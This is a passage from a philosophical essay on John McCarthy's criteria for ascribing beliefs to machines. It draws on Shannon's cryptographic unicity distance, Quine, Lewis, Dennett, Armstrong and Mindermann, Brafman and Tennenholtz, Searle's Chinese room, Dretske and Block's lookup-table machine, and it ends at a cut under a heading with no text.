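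Stegenga (2015), in a reply also called *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubted that scientists often have this kind of information. We can easily measure the simplicity of a statistical model by counting its adjustable numbers. But when biologists in the 1940s debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA, neither theory had such numbers to count. Consistency is similarly hard to measure in a set of beliefs, even in bits, because the number of contradictions depends on how we write the sentences down.

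Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, suggests using grades, which are something between rankings and measurements. A scientist grades each theory on each quality, using the same scale from excellent to poor throughout. Infinitely many rules for combining these grades meet a set of conditions much like Arrow's. Boyer-Kassem then adds a limit on how much a mistaken grade can affect the result, which leaves only Majority Judgment. This rule gives each theory its median grade and breaks ties using the grades nearest the median.

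If we treat the scores in the table as grades, the short list wins under Majority Judgment, with a middle grade of 3 against 2 for the split list. It wins despite having the worst possible grade for behaviour, because the rule ignores which condition each grade is for. If we count behaviour twice, the split list wins. The weights also change the result in Boyer-Kassem's own example, where Ptolemy beats Copernicus if all the qualities count equally but loses if simplicity counts double. So even a unique rule for combining grades doesn't determine the weights.

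### Letting the purpose decide

When the criteria conflict and have no set weights, the purpose of the ascription, such as prediction or repair, can help decide how much each criterion counts. McCarthy himself used repair this way in the case of the thermostat with cut wires.

Which list is most useful depends on a person's purpose. Someone waiting for a parcel behind door 3 only wants to know whether it will be late, so the short list is enough. A dispatcher who has to predict both the cart's routes and what it will tell visitors needs the split list. The designer of the next model may prefer the full list, because it shows the contradiction that the new program must prevent.

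A technician correcting the cart's memory will want the stored list, because it contains exactly the sentences she can edit. "Door 3 is unlocked" is not among them, so she would waste time looking for it. No weighting of the existing conditions would rank this list above all the others, but her purpose adds a new condition, that each belief should correspond to something in memory. A purpose can therefore change which conditions we use as well as how much they count.

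This makes it harder to say whether the cart believes that door 3 is unlocked. The person waiting for the parcel can treat her short list as part of a longer one, so she needn't disagree with the dispatcher. The technician does disagree with him if she says that the cart can work out that the door is unlocked but doesn't believe it. She and the dispatcher can avoid misunderstanding each other by saying whether they mean what the cart has in memory or what it would answer.

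Purposes also don't always determine exactly how much weight each criterion should get. If a wrong prediction about the route wastes ten minutes and a longer list takes five seconds to read, the dispatcher has good reason to care far more about behaviour than about economy. It is much harder to say how much a contradiction should matter to him if the cart never acts on both sides of it at once.

Not every purpose is a good reason for ascribing a belief. A company that sells carts might like to tell customers that its carts believe in punctuality. But if the carts are no more punctual than others, this ascription doesn't help anyone who has to work with them. Understanding, predicting, repairing and improving a machine all depend on an accurate account of its behaviour, so an ascription made for any of these purposes must give behaviour some weight.

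## Do the criteria pick out one set of beliefs?

Two observers may agree on the purpose of an ascription and the weight of each condition, and still arrive at different belief sets that meet the criteria equally well. McCarthy noted that a second-order definition may be satisfied by no belief predicate, or by more than one. He admitted that his criteria were somewhat vague, and said this would be bad if widely different ascriptions for the same machine could all meet them. But he thought radically different and equally good ascriptions were unlikely for systems of practical interest.

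His evidence came from ordinary life. If our standards for ascribing beliefs allowed radically different answers, we would keep running into unresolvable ambiguities about the beliefs of people we know.

McCarthy expected that further thought would make the criteria somewhat more precise, but he wanted them to stay rather vague so that they would cover a family of cases. He thought precise axioms for belief belonged in particular programs, which would need such axioms in order to reason about what others believe.

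### Vagueness and indeterminacy

A concept is vague if it has borderline cases. Suppose a customer saw on a timetable a month ago that her flight leaves at noon, and hesitates when someone asks about it. There may be no definite answer to whether she still believes this. But nobody would say she believes the flight leaves at three.

Indeterminacy is more serious. Suppose a booking program refuses to sell seats on a flight. One observer says it believes the flight is full and wants to avoid overbooking. Another says it believes the flight is empty and wants to keep it that way. Both answers are definite, and they contradict each other. If nothing about the program favours one answer over the other, what it believes about the flight is indeterminate.

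McCarthy could accept vagueness, as his example of Mount Everest shows, and he later advised people to study clear cases first. But indeterminacy of the kind in the booking example would undermine his reason for ascribing beliefs, which was to convey information. If "it believes the flight is full" is no better an ascription than "it believes the flight is empty", we learn little from either.

### The cryptogram

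McCarthy compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram. We guess what kind of cipher the sender used and what parts of the text mean, and we stop when we have a cipher that would produce the cryptogram from a plausible message. We never prove that our solution is the only one, but people almost never find a second solution unless the cryptogram is very short.

In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, worked out how long a coded message must be to have only one likely solution. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout the message, has 26! possible keys, so specifying one takes about 88.4 bits. A letter chosen at random from 26 carries 4.7 bits, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5, because we can partly guess it from the letters around it. The difference, 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy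 of English.

If we decipher a message of *N* letters with a wrong key, we get something close to a random string, and only about one random string in 2^(3.2*N*) is readable English. So we can expect

number of wrong keys that give readable English ≈ 2^(88.4 − 3.2*N*)

This is about 22 million for 20 letters, 0.4 for 28 letters and one in a trillion for 40. For short messages it is higher than the number of different readings, because keys that differ only in letters the message doesn't use give the same reading. The number falls to one when *N* is 88.4 ÷ 3.2, or about 28. Shannon called this length the unicity distance. In practice, people can usually find several solutions to a cryptogram of 20 letters, but they nearly always find only one for 30 letters.

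With too little text, the most plausible solution may be wrong. One of Shannon's examples was a fragment of "increases" in a cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places. After four letters, the correct reading, "crea", had a probability of 37%, and a wrong reading, "pern", had 63%. The fifth letter settled it, because the two readings were now "creas" and "pernf".

More text doesn't help, though, if the key is random and as long as the message. Each new letter then adds 4.7 bits of key but only 3.2 bits of redundancy, so the cryptogram has more readable solutions as it gets longer.

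To apply this to machines, we have to know what corresponds to the English message. McCarthy matched the general idea of a cipher with his second-order definition *β*, and the particular cipher with the belief predicate *B*, but he didn't say what the message was. The best candidate is the history of beliefs and goals we get by applying *B* to the machine's states. We recognise English because most strings of letters aren't English. Similarly, most histories of beliefs and goals make no sense as the history of a believer, because they include beliefs that appear for no reason, contradict one another or have nothing to do with what the machine does next. McCarthy's criteria rule these out, so they serve the same purpose as redundancy in English.

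If this is right, a thermostat is like a very short cryptogram, and watching it for a year hardly lengthens the text because its behavior repeats. A chatbot or a person gives us far more evidence to work with, as long as we keep the belief predicate fixed while the evidence comes in. If an observer instead explains each awkward new action by adding a fragment, a goal or a one-off mistake, the key grows with the message, and no amount of evidence will lead to a single answer.

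We can't use the analogy to work out how much of a machine's behaviour corresponds to 28 letters. We know how redundant English is because we have text that we already know to be English, but we have no collection of belief histories that we know to be correct without first ascribing the beliefs.

### What the good predicates have in common

McCarthy's rule for individual beliefs covers the case where several predicates tie. A machine believes *p* only if every reasonably good predicate assigns *p* to it. If these predicates give it the belief sets Bel₁(*s*) to Belₙ(*s*), its beliefs are their intersection:

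Bel\*(*s*) = Bel₁(*s*) ∩ Bel₂(*s*) ∩ … ∩ Belₙ(*s*)

McCarthy's thermostat is a problem for this rule. Suppose the dial is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 18. On the simple predicate, the thermostat believes "The room is too cold". On the richer one, it believes "It is 18 degrees" and "It should be 20 degrees". McCarthy wasn't sure which predicate was better, so presumably both are reasonably good. But they ascribe no sentence in common, so by his rule the thermostat believes nothing.

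We can repair this by adding obvious consequences to the richer set. The two temperatures imply that the room is colder than it should be, but this isn't quite the same as "too cold", because the simple predicate counts a room at 19.5 degrees as OK. We also need the rule that a room is too cold when it is at least a degree below the right temperature. With that rule, both sets contain "The room is too cold", so the thermostat believes it. McCarthy said that thermostats do no reasoning, but this one has to compare the two temperatures in some way before it can signal the furnace, so the step seems easy enough to count. However, "It is 18 degrees" is only in the richer set, so we can no longer say that the thermostat believes it, or that it is wrong by three degrees.

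The intersection of the sets still meets some of McCarthy's conditions. If all the sets are closed under the same rule of inference, so is the intersection. With modus ponens, for example, if *p* and *p*→*q* are in every set, then *q* is in every set and therefore in the intersection. The intersection is also consistent if even one of the sets is, because removing sentences can't create a contradiction. It is economical as well, since it is no larger than the smallest set.

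But the intersection of several good belief sets may not itself be a good belief set. It may not explain what the machine does. In an earlier example, one observer explained the booking program's refusal by saying it believed the flight was full, and another by saying it believed the customer was banned. The intersection of their belief sets is empty, so it explains nothing. An intersection can also contain a belief without the reasons for it, as it would if both observers added "I shouldn't sell this seat". If the program had just acquired that belief, it would seem to have done so for no reason, which goes against the condition on change.

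The result also depends on how good a predicate must be to count as "reasonably good". If only the best predicate counts, the machine believes everything that predicate assigns to it. Admitting more predicates can remove beliefs but never add any, so a single eccentric predicate that barely qualifies can remove most of the machine's beliefs.

A less drastic method is to weigh the candidates. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) models people as inferring goals, beliefs and plans that explain an agent's actions, then judging statements about its beliefs against what they inferred. Suppose an observer has three explanations of the booking program, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the third leaves out the belief that the flight is full. By McCarthy's rule, if all three are reasonably good, the program doesn't believe that the flight is full. An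 observer who adds the probabilities of the first two would be 90% confident that it does.

This works well if one of the explanations is correct and we don't know which. If there is no fact about which is correct, it is hard to say what the 90% is a probability of.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The best-known argument that there may be no fact about which set of beliefs is right concerns translation. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who visits people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit". But the speaker might have said the same thing on the same occasions if the word meant an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist can ask whether this gavagai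 is the same as that one, but first he has to translate "the same", and he can choose a translation that fits either answer. Quine concluded that two conflicting translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and neither would be the right one.

A belief predicate is rather like a translation manual, because it matches a machine's states with sentences of our language. So we can look for rival predicates, like Quine's rival manuals. We could replace the thermostat's beliefs about the room with beliefs that the air around its sensor is too cold, OK or too hot, and give it the goal that this air should be OK. These three beliefs change at the same moments as the three about the room, are just as consistent, and fit every design of thermostat equally well. If someone holds a candle under the thermostat, one observer will say that it has a false belief about the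 room and the other that it has a true belief about the air at its sensor, but both will make the same predictions about the heat.

McCarthy's criteria don't separate these two predicates. We prefer the one about the room because people buy thermostats to heat rooms, and because a false belief conveniently explains the candle's effect. But McCarthy could reply that the two aren't radically different, since replacing a few words turns either into the other, and a repairer who switched between them would do nothing differently. Quine's example of rabbits and rabbit parts is similar. A stronger challenge to McCarthy would need a radically different rival, more like "the flight is empty".

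In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a man called Karl could determine what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. He listed several constraints on the answer. For example, Karl should mostly believe what someone with his evidence ought to believe, and should act in ways that would serve his desires if his beliefs were true. These two constraints are close to McCarthy's conditions on change and action. Lewis thought that if someone proved that two different solutions fit the constraints perfectly, this would only show that we hadn't found all the constraints.

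Lewis called this a credo, and it is more a policy than an argument. Someone who follows it will respond to any tie by looking for another criterion. That may well be sensible, but it means no example could ever count against uniqueness. The credo also applies only to perfect solutions. McCarthy's conditions often conflict, so most good ascriptions are compromises, and two different compromises can be equally good.

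Daniel Dennett described such a case in "Real Patterns" (1991). Two observers find different patterns in the same behaviour. Each can predict most of it, but they treat different parts as noise. Dennett held that both patterns could be successful ways of ascribing beliefs to one person, even though they lead to different predictions, and that no deeper fact would show which beliefs the person really had.

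Two different sets of beliefs can have the same total description length, as discussed earlier. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. One observer ascribes beliefs to it that take 300 bits to state and predicts 90% of the decisions correctly. Another ascribes beliefs that take 367 bits and predicts 92%. If the errors follow no pattern, listing them takes about 469 bits for the first observer and 402 for the second, so both descriptions total about 769 bits. If the observers never make a mistake about the same decision, their predictions differ on 180 of the 1,000.

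This tie won't last if the error rates stay the same. After another 1,000 decisions, the first description takes 1,238 bits and the second only 1,171. For a tie to last, the two observers must always be wrong equally often, but about different decisions. That is possible but would be quite a coincidence, so Dennett's argument gives us little reason to expect lasting ties in practice. Rivals that make exactly the same predictions are harder to deal with, because no further evidence can separate them.

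### Goals and errors

Rivals of this kind are easy to construct if we can choose both what an agent wants and how well it pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a preference for simple explanations would rule out such rivals. They were thinking of AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them.

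In their model, a policy π is a complete list of what the agent does in every situation. A reward function *R* represents its goals by giving each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner *p* takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it covers everything that comes between the agent's goals and its actions, including biases and mistakes. An explanation of the agent's behaviour is a pair (*p*, *R*) such that

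*p*(*R*) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the agent for longer won't help. They then point out that any reward function can explain any policy, because there is always a planner that returns this policy whatever the reward. Here are four explanations of the thermostat:

| What it wants | How it acts |
|---|---|
| The room to be OK | It does what best achieves its goal |
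| The room not to be OK | It does what worst achieves its goal |
| Nothing | It does the same things whatever its goals are |
| To do exactly what it does in each situation | It does what it wants most at that moment |

In machine learning, preferring simpler explanations often solves problems of this sort. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They proved that the last two rows are always among the simplest explanations, because any explanation contains enough information to work out the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into "it wants nothing" or "it wants to do exactly this". They also proved that the second row is about as simple as the first, because reversing both the goal and the planner takes very little code.

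These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which such conversions are short. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long and all the others are very long, and there is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a person is much more complicated than its silly rivals, so a preference for simplicity would mislead us. A full account of someone's biases would have to include, for example, how much the last digits of her social security number affect what she will pay for chocolate, and why they have less effect on what she will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and change their minds about it when someone argues with them. These complications make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it.

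So McCarthy's economy condition can't pick out one set of beliefs on its own, and he never meant it to. His condition on action says that the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals, which rules out the second and third rows. There is good reason to accept this condition, because wanting something partly consists in tending to bring it about. If a thermostat reliably keeps the room comfortable, it is very odd to say that it wants the room to be uncomfortable and keeps failing.

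The fourth row is harder to exclude, since a machine that wants to do exactly what it does is perfectly rational. We can't write that goal down, though, until we know what the machine will do. Suppose a corridor is closed and a delivery cart has to find a new route. An observer who thinks the cart wants to deliver its parcel can predict that it will look for another way round. An observer who ascribes to it a separate desire for each turn has to predict the turns first, probably by asking how a cart could deliver its parcel. This difference doesn't show up if we know the whole policy, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. But it matters a great deal to McCarthy, who wanted ascriptions for cases where we know much less.

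The booking program is rational whether it thinks the flight is full or wants the flight to stay empty. The condition on change helps to choose between these explanations. If the program stopped selling seats just after the airline sent the message "Flight full", the belief that the flight is full came from the message, while the desire to keep it empty appeared without a source. But this assumes that we know what the message means. It also relies on where the program's beliefs come from, not just on its behaviour, which McCarthy's definition allows and Armstrong and Mindermann's model doesn't.

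Armstrong and Mindermann noticed that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. They concluded that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, such as assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, and that people didn't learn these from observation. This weakens McCarthy's argument from our acquaintances. We may rarely notice ambiguities in what our friends believe because we all start from the same assumptions, rather than because the evidence and the criteria allow only one answer. But McCarthy called a belief predicate good if it agrees with our ideas of what the machine would believe, so his definition already relied on our shared assumptions.

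### What we have to know first

In the 1990s, the computer scientists Brafman and Tennenholtz turned McCarthy's proposal into a formal method. In *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling* (1994), they asked where ascribed beliefs come from and when we can treat something as having beliefs. A year later, in *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*, they restated the model and used it to predict what a robot would do next.

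The robot is looking for a can that is at A, B or C, and recognises it from two metres away. Its beliefs are the set of places where it thinks the can might be. If the set is {A, B}, it believes that the can is at A or B and not at C. The robot prefers short trips, so a trip of *x* metres has a value of 30 − *x*. Suppose it plans to travel about 11 metres to check A and then, if necessary, another 4 metres to check B. This plan is worth 19 if the can is at A and 15 if it is at B.

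The robot also needs a way to choose between plans when it is uncertain. A cautious robot judges each plan by its worst outcome, which here is 15, a rule known as maximin. Another robot might use the average, which is 17. Brafman and Tennenholtz then assume that the robot always follows a plan that is best by its own rule, given its beliefs and preferences. They call this the agency hypothesis.

Suppose we see the robot set off on a path towards A and B. If it believed the can was at A, it would head straight there. If it thought the can might be in any of the three places, it would do better to go up the middle. Only {A, B} fits the path, so we ascribe that belief. We can then predict that it will keep going until it can see whether the can is at A or B, and will turn right if it sees the can at B.

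Before we can work out the beliefs, we need to know quite a lot:

- the robot's possible situations and actions, and what each action leads to
- what the robot wants
- how it chooses when it is uncertain
- that the agency hypothesis holds

If we change the second item, the answer changes. A robot that wanted to stay away from the can might take the same path because it believed the can was at C. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore assume a solution to part of the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. They think this is reasonable for machines because a machine usually acts on behalf of its designer and reflects the designer's goals and beliefs. It seems less reasonable for a language model, whose developers can't be sure what goals, if any, it has picked up in training.

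Even with all this information, several belief sets may fit. Brafman and Tennenholtz then look for the one that makes the fewest assumptions, leaving open as many possibilities as it can. This is close to McCarthy's intersection. If one belief set allows the possible worlds W₁ and another allows W₂, the sentences they share are those true throughout W₁ ∪ W₂.

In their model, the shared beliefs can still explain the behaviour. Suppose a robot turns left at a fork where the left path leads to A and B and the right path leads to C. The belief that the can is at A explains this, and so does the belief that it is at B. The two sets share the belief that it is at A or B, which explains the turn just as well. More generally, if a cautious (maximin) robot would choose the same plan under each set of beliefs, it would also choose that plan under the beliefs they share. This works because the goals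 stay the same and each set includes all its consequences. If one set contained only the sentence "The can is at A" and the other only "The can is at B", they would share nothing, as with the thermostat.

The same model gives a reason to doubt that behaviour reveals how beliefs change. Brafman and Tennenholtz call a sequence of beliefs admissible if the agent keeps every possibility that fits its new information and starts afresh only when none fits. They identify a large class of agents whose behaviour always fits admissible beliefs, even if their beliefs change in some other way. So we can usually assume that a machine changes its beliefs this way, but its behaviour may not show whether it does.

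Later work partly addressed how to choose between the remaining models. In *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997) proposed two criteria and gave conditions under which they lead to a single choice. The robot still believes all the consequences of its beliefs, though, which real machines don't. In *Belief ascription under bounded resources*, Alechina and Logan (2010) studied reasoners with limited memory and computing power that have to work out one another's beliefs and rules of inference. They showed that a correct answer isn't guaranteed, even in the limit. So, unlike with an ordinary cryptogram, we can't assume that more evidence will eventually settle what a limited reasoner believes. Alechina and Logan also proposed a way round this for agents that are feasible to build.

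### A program with a known answer

McCarthy suggested testing his criteria on a case where we already know the answer. Suppose we design a program like his advice taker, which reasons from stored sentences and does whatever it concludes will advance its goals. It may also hold other data, such as a television picture, but it has sentences that state what these data represent. We know what this program should believe because we put the sentences there. McCarthy hoped that a predicate assigning it those sentences as beliefs would satisfy his definition. He said it would be somewhat embarrassing if an entirely different set satisfied the definition as well or better.

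Under the criteria, a machine's beliefs can include sentences it doesn't store and exclude some that it does. The best descriptions of the cart with the locked door included a conclusion that was not in its memory. McCarthy wouldn't have minded this, since he wanted belief sets to contain obvious consequences, and adding them hardly produces an entirely different set. But he would have left out the program's rules of inference. A program can use modus ponens without believing it, and to believe it the program would need a language in which it could make statements about sentences.

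We could ascribe an entirely different set of beliefs to a program that has little contact with the world. Suppose it only proves theorems in plane projective geometry, where any two points lie on exactly one line and any two lines meet at exactly one point. If we swap "point" with "line" and "lie on" with "meet at" in any theorem, we get another theorem. We could therefore read every stored sentence about points as a belief about lines, and the other way round. The new belief set is as consistent, small and rich in consequences as the old one, and the two sets change together.

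McCarthy's condition on assertions rules out the reversed reading if the program prints its results and we take the word "point" in them to mean a point. A camera or a drawing arm would give us a stronger reason to reject that reading. If the program draws a dot whenever it has to show a "point", the reversed reading no longer explains what it does. A booking program or a delivery cart has thousands of such connections with flights, customers and doors, so it is very hard to think of a complete rival set of beliefs that would meet the criteria.

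We can't give a language model the same test, because nobody built it from a list of sentences. The closest substitute is a model with an implanted belief, like the ones Slocum and colleagues trained on documents about cakes and gravity. But they knew only what the documents said, and were trying to find out whether the models had come to believe it.

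## Does a machine that meets the criteria really believe anything?

John Searle once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy named three: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was just right. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints Searle's account of the exchange, where he says he admires McCarthy's courage. But Searle thought the answer was plainly false, and that no theory that led to it could be a theory of the mind.

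### Searle's objection

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is best known for the Chinese room. Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for responding to Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The rules are so good that people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions in English equally well, but he understands only the English ones. Since he does everything a computer running the same program would do, he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

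Searle discusses the thermostat in a digression that he acknowledges is assertion rather than argument. He says the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and that thermostats, telephones and adding machines don't. Any such fact is a counterexample to a theory that denies it, so the theory is false. He asks the reader to think hard for one minute about what it would take for the "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, which could be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious.

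McCarthy had already refused to answer objections of the form "unless it also does X", and a demand for nervous beliefs looks like one of these. Searle's better objection was that a theory of the mind should explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. If thermostats have beliefs, then "the mind is everywhere" and the theory fails to explain that distinction. Searle added that the distinction has to be intrinsic to the systems. If it depended on the observer, anyone could treat people as nonmental and hurricanes as mental.

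### McCarthy's reply

In his *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), McCarthy said that Searle had misunderstood him as holding that all machinery has beliefs, including light switches and telephones. He thought it useful to ascribe beliefs to a system only when this is the best way to express what someone knows about it, and when the beliefs satisfy axioms like the conditions he gave in 1979. Thermostats sometimes qualify. For example, if we tell a child that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, she can use what she knows about fooling people to work out what the furnace will do.

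We can test this reply on a light switch. Suppose we say that a switch in the "up" position believes someone wants the light on, and that its goal is to give people what they want. This accounts for everything the switch does. If a falling book knocks the switch up, we can even say that it has a false belief. None of the seven conditions clearly rules this out. The ascription fails because anyone who could use it already knows the simpler fact that the switch is up.

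So McCarthy can distinguish thermostats from light switches, and his criteria don't imply that everything has a mind. But the distinction depends on what people know and how they can best express it. A child may need to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, while a heating engineer doesn't. Searle objected to this kind of dependence on the beholder.

Searle developed this point in his reply to his commentators. He distinguished intrinsic intentionality (intentionality is the property of being about something) from observer-relative ascriptions of it. If we say that President Carter believes he can win the election, we are reporting a psychological fact about Carter. If we say that the German sentence "Es regnet" means that it's raining, we are describing how German speakers use the sentence, not crediting it with a mental state. Searle thought that talk of a thermostat's beliefs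 was also observer-relative. He denied that science could surprise us here, as it did when physicists found that a solid table is mostly empty space, because we already know all the relevant facts about thermostats. To show that a thermostat had beliefs in the sense that Searle himself had them, he thought, we would have to discover something like a nervous system in it.

In his notes, McCarthy (1986) answered that our everyday mental notions were never about neurons. Children ascribe beliefs to people and animals because doing so explains their behaviour. He also denied that an observer can give a program whatever meaning she likes, since the program has to run and this limits what its parts can mean. This is a fair reply about the hurricane, because anyone who says that it wants to reach Florida must also find beliefs that explain why it turned out to sea.

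### What if we know the program?

Searle and McCarthy disagree most sharply about a machine whose workings we understand. Searle granted that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, it would be rational to ascribe mental states to it, as long as we knew nothing more. Once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour, we would stop ascribing them. McCarthy gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when we have its complete text.

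Searle's rule is hard to apply to animals. He thought we ascribe mental states to dogs partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and partly because they are made of similar stuff to us. If neuroscientists learned to predict a dog's every movement from its neurons, the first reason would disappear, but few people would conclude that the dog had never wanted anything. Our main reason must then be that dogs are made of similar stuff. Searle accepted that Martians with quite different brains might have mental states, and said it was an empirical question which materials have the right causal powers. But he didn't say what those powers are, beyond the power to produce mental states, so we can't use them to test a machine.

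They also disagreed about who or what might hold the beliefs. One of Searle's stories is about a customer who gets a badly burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked in Chinese whether the customer ate the hamburger, the man in the room hands back symbols that mean "no". Many of Searle's critics said the whole system understands the story, even though the man doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word.

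McCarthy called the man in the Chinese room Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out Dr. Jekyll, after Stevenson's novel. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy thought that Jekyll did, if he met certain other conditions for understanding. By the criteria for belief, we would need two belief predicates for one body. One would ascribe to Jekyll the belief that the customer in the story didn't eat the hamburger, while the other would ascribe to Hyde only beliefs about squiggles and rules. This is no stranger than one computer running two programs that store contradictory facts.

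Searle thought this reply would count too many things as understanding, because a stomach also processes information at some level of description, and nobody thinks that stomachs understand anything. McCarthy's criteria let us exclude the stomach by checking whether we learn anything from ascribing beliefs and goals to it that we can't learn from the physiology of digestion. We do learn a great deal by using beliefs and goals to explain the Chinese answers, including what the next answer is likely to be.

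### Dretske: does the state mean anything to the machine?

The philosopher Fred Dretske, in books and papers of the 1980s, gave a more specific account of what a thermostat lacks. He pointed out that when a soprano shatters a glass with a high note, the glass breaks because of the note's pitch and loudness, and the meaning of the words she sings has nothing to do with it. Dretske thought that a state is a belief only if its meaning helps to explain what it does within the system.

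In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that turns on the heat. The bend indicates the temperature, but it controls the heat because an engineer knew this and wired the strip accordingly. The meaning mattered only to the engineer. A rat that gets a shock soon after each tone, by contrast, learns to jump when it hears one. Some state of its brain registers the tone, and learning gives that state control over the jump because it registers the tone. The state's meaning therefore explains how the rat's brain is wired, without anyone outside the rat having to know that meaning.

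McCarthy's conditions don't include anything like this. His condition on change covers where a machine's beliefs come from, but not why its internal states have the effects they have. Suppose one heating controller is built with the right connections, and another acquires the same ones by trial and error in use. Every belief predicate that is good for one is good for the other, but for Dretske only the second is a candidate for having beliefs of its own.

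This is awkward for software. If we copy the memory of the controller that learned into a new one, the new controller behaves identically but never learned anything. We then have to say either that it has no beliefs or that it inherited the first controller's history when we copied the memory. Companies run thousands of copies of a single language model, and a user who wants to know what her copy will say has no reason to care which of them went through training. McCarthy's criteria suit her purposes better because they don't mention history.

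Someone who accepts Dretske's demand still has more reason to ascribe beliefs to language models than to thermostats. Training, rather than a designer, strengthens an internal state's influence on a language model's output, and it does so because that influence improves the output. This is at least similar to what happens in the rat. It is less clear what such a state means. If training rewards only the prediction of text, a state that helps may indicate where Paris is, or just what people write about Paris. Hofweber and colleagues' argument about training for truthfulness concerns the same distinction.

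### Block's table

In a 1981 paper, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold any sensible conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers have written down a sensible reply to everything a person might say first, then to everything the person might say next, and so on. The machine looks up the conversation so far in a giant table of these replies and prints the one that follows. Although the machine talks like an intelligent person, Block thought it obvious that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers and none to the machine.

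Block was writing about intelligence, but we can ask whether his machine meets the criteria for belief. Suppose a user mentions that her dog is called Rex. From then on, the machine is in a part of the table where the replies fit that fact. We can define a belief predicate that assigns "the dog is called Rex" to every place in that part. The belief arrived in a message and persists, as the condition on change requires. If the programmers were careful, the machine also gives the right answer about obvious consequences, doesn't contradict itself and asserts what it believes. Ascribing the belief is also far shorter than describing the table, which is the alternative.

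So Block's machine meets the criteria, and much more impressively than a thermostat does. McCarthy's definition refers to internal states but doesn't specify how they must store a belief. In a vet's booking program, a clerk can change a dog's name from "Rex" to "Max" in one place, and the reminders, the labels and the answers on the phone all change. Changing one entry in Block's machine changes only one reply at one point in one conversation, so nothing in it functions as a single belief about the dog's name. Someone who thinks this disqualifies the machine has to add a condition about how beliefs produce behaviour.

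McCarthy could reply that no such machine will ever exist. If a person can choose between 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 20 turns, the table has to cover

1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰

conversations, which is billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. This doesn't refute Block, who only needed the machine to be possible in principle. But it does show that language models work differently. A model with 70 billion weights can't have a separate entry for each conversation, so it must use the same weights to produce replies in a vast number of them. Whether it uses anything like a belief to do this is a question for experiments.

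### Ascriptionism

McCarthy thought that arguments over such cases were mostly a waste of time. In his unpublished notes on *Ascriptionism*, one version of which he subtitled "a hypothesis or doctrine or dogma", he proposed that we regard belief "as an ascription rather than as an intrinsic property". On this view, things have beliefs only in the sense that it is useful to ascribe beliefs to them. If so, much of the philosophical work on where belief begins and ends is "useless pedantry". McCarthy thought a scientific mistake had led philosophers to study questions that have no answers, not that they were pedants by nature.

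McCarthy recommended instead studying the central cases of belief, on which almost everyone agrees. He thought researchers should ask how beliefs relate to wants and intentions in common situations, and expect to express the answers in approximate theories.

Ascriptionism may not make belief subjective. McCarthy compared a child ascribing beliefs with a physicist ascribing momentum or entropy. Neither can directly observe what they ascribe, and both ascribe it because it makes sense of what they do observe. The comparison is stronger than he made it look, because momentum and entropy depend on an observer's choices. A train passenger's momentum depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, and the entropy of a gas depends on which details the physicist decides to ignore. Once she has made these choices, she can still get the value wrong. Belief may likewise depend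 on an observer's choices and still be something the observer can be mistaken about.

McCarthy also warned against mistaken ascriptions, which is a problem if having a property just consists in its being useful to ascribe. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, he wrote that we must not ascribe to a machine properties it doesn't have, since people easily fool themselves when they want to believe something. On the usefulness view, he can only mean that such an ascription would serve us badly. That works for the user who thinks the terminal hates him, because he will make poor predictions and may break it. It works less well for a lonely person who is happier for thinking that a chatbot loves her. To call her mistaken, we have to count only some kinds of usefulness, such as helping people to explain and predict behaviour. McCarthy's 1979 definition of a useful ascription did roughly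 that.

It is also odd that McCarthy, who advised against limiting cases, is best known in philosophy for his thermostat example. In his reply to Searle, he defended it by arguing that a formal theory has to cover simple cases as well as interesting ones, as arithmetic has to include 0 and 1. But mathematicians include 0 because the general laws work better with it. If a reader of Searle finds that including thermostats makes the theory of belief harder to accept, she can leave them out and start with dogs under McCarthy's own principles.

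### The intentional stance

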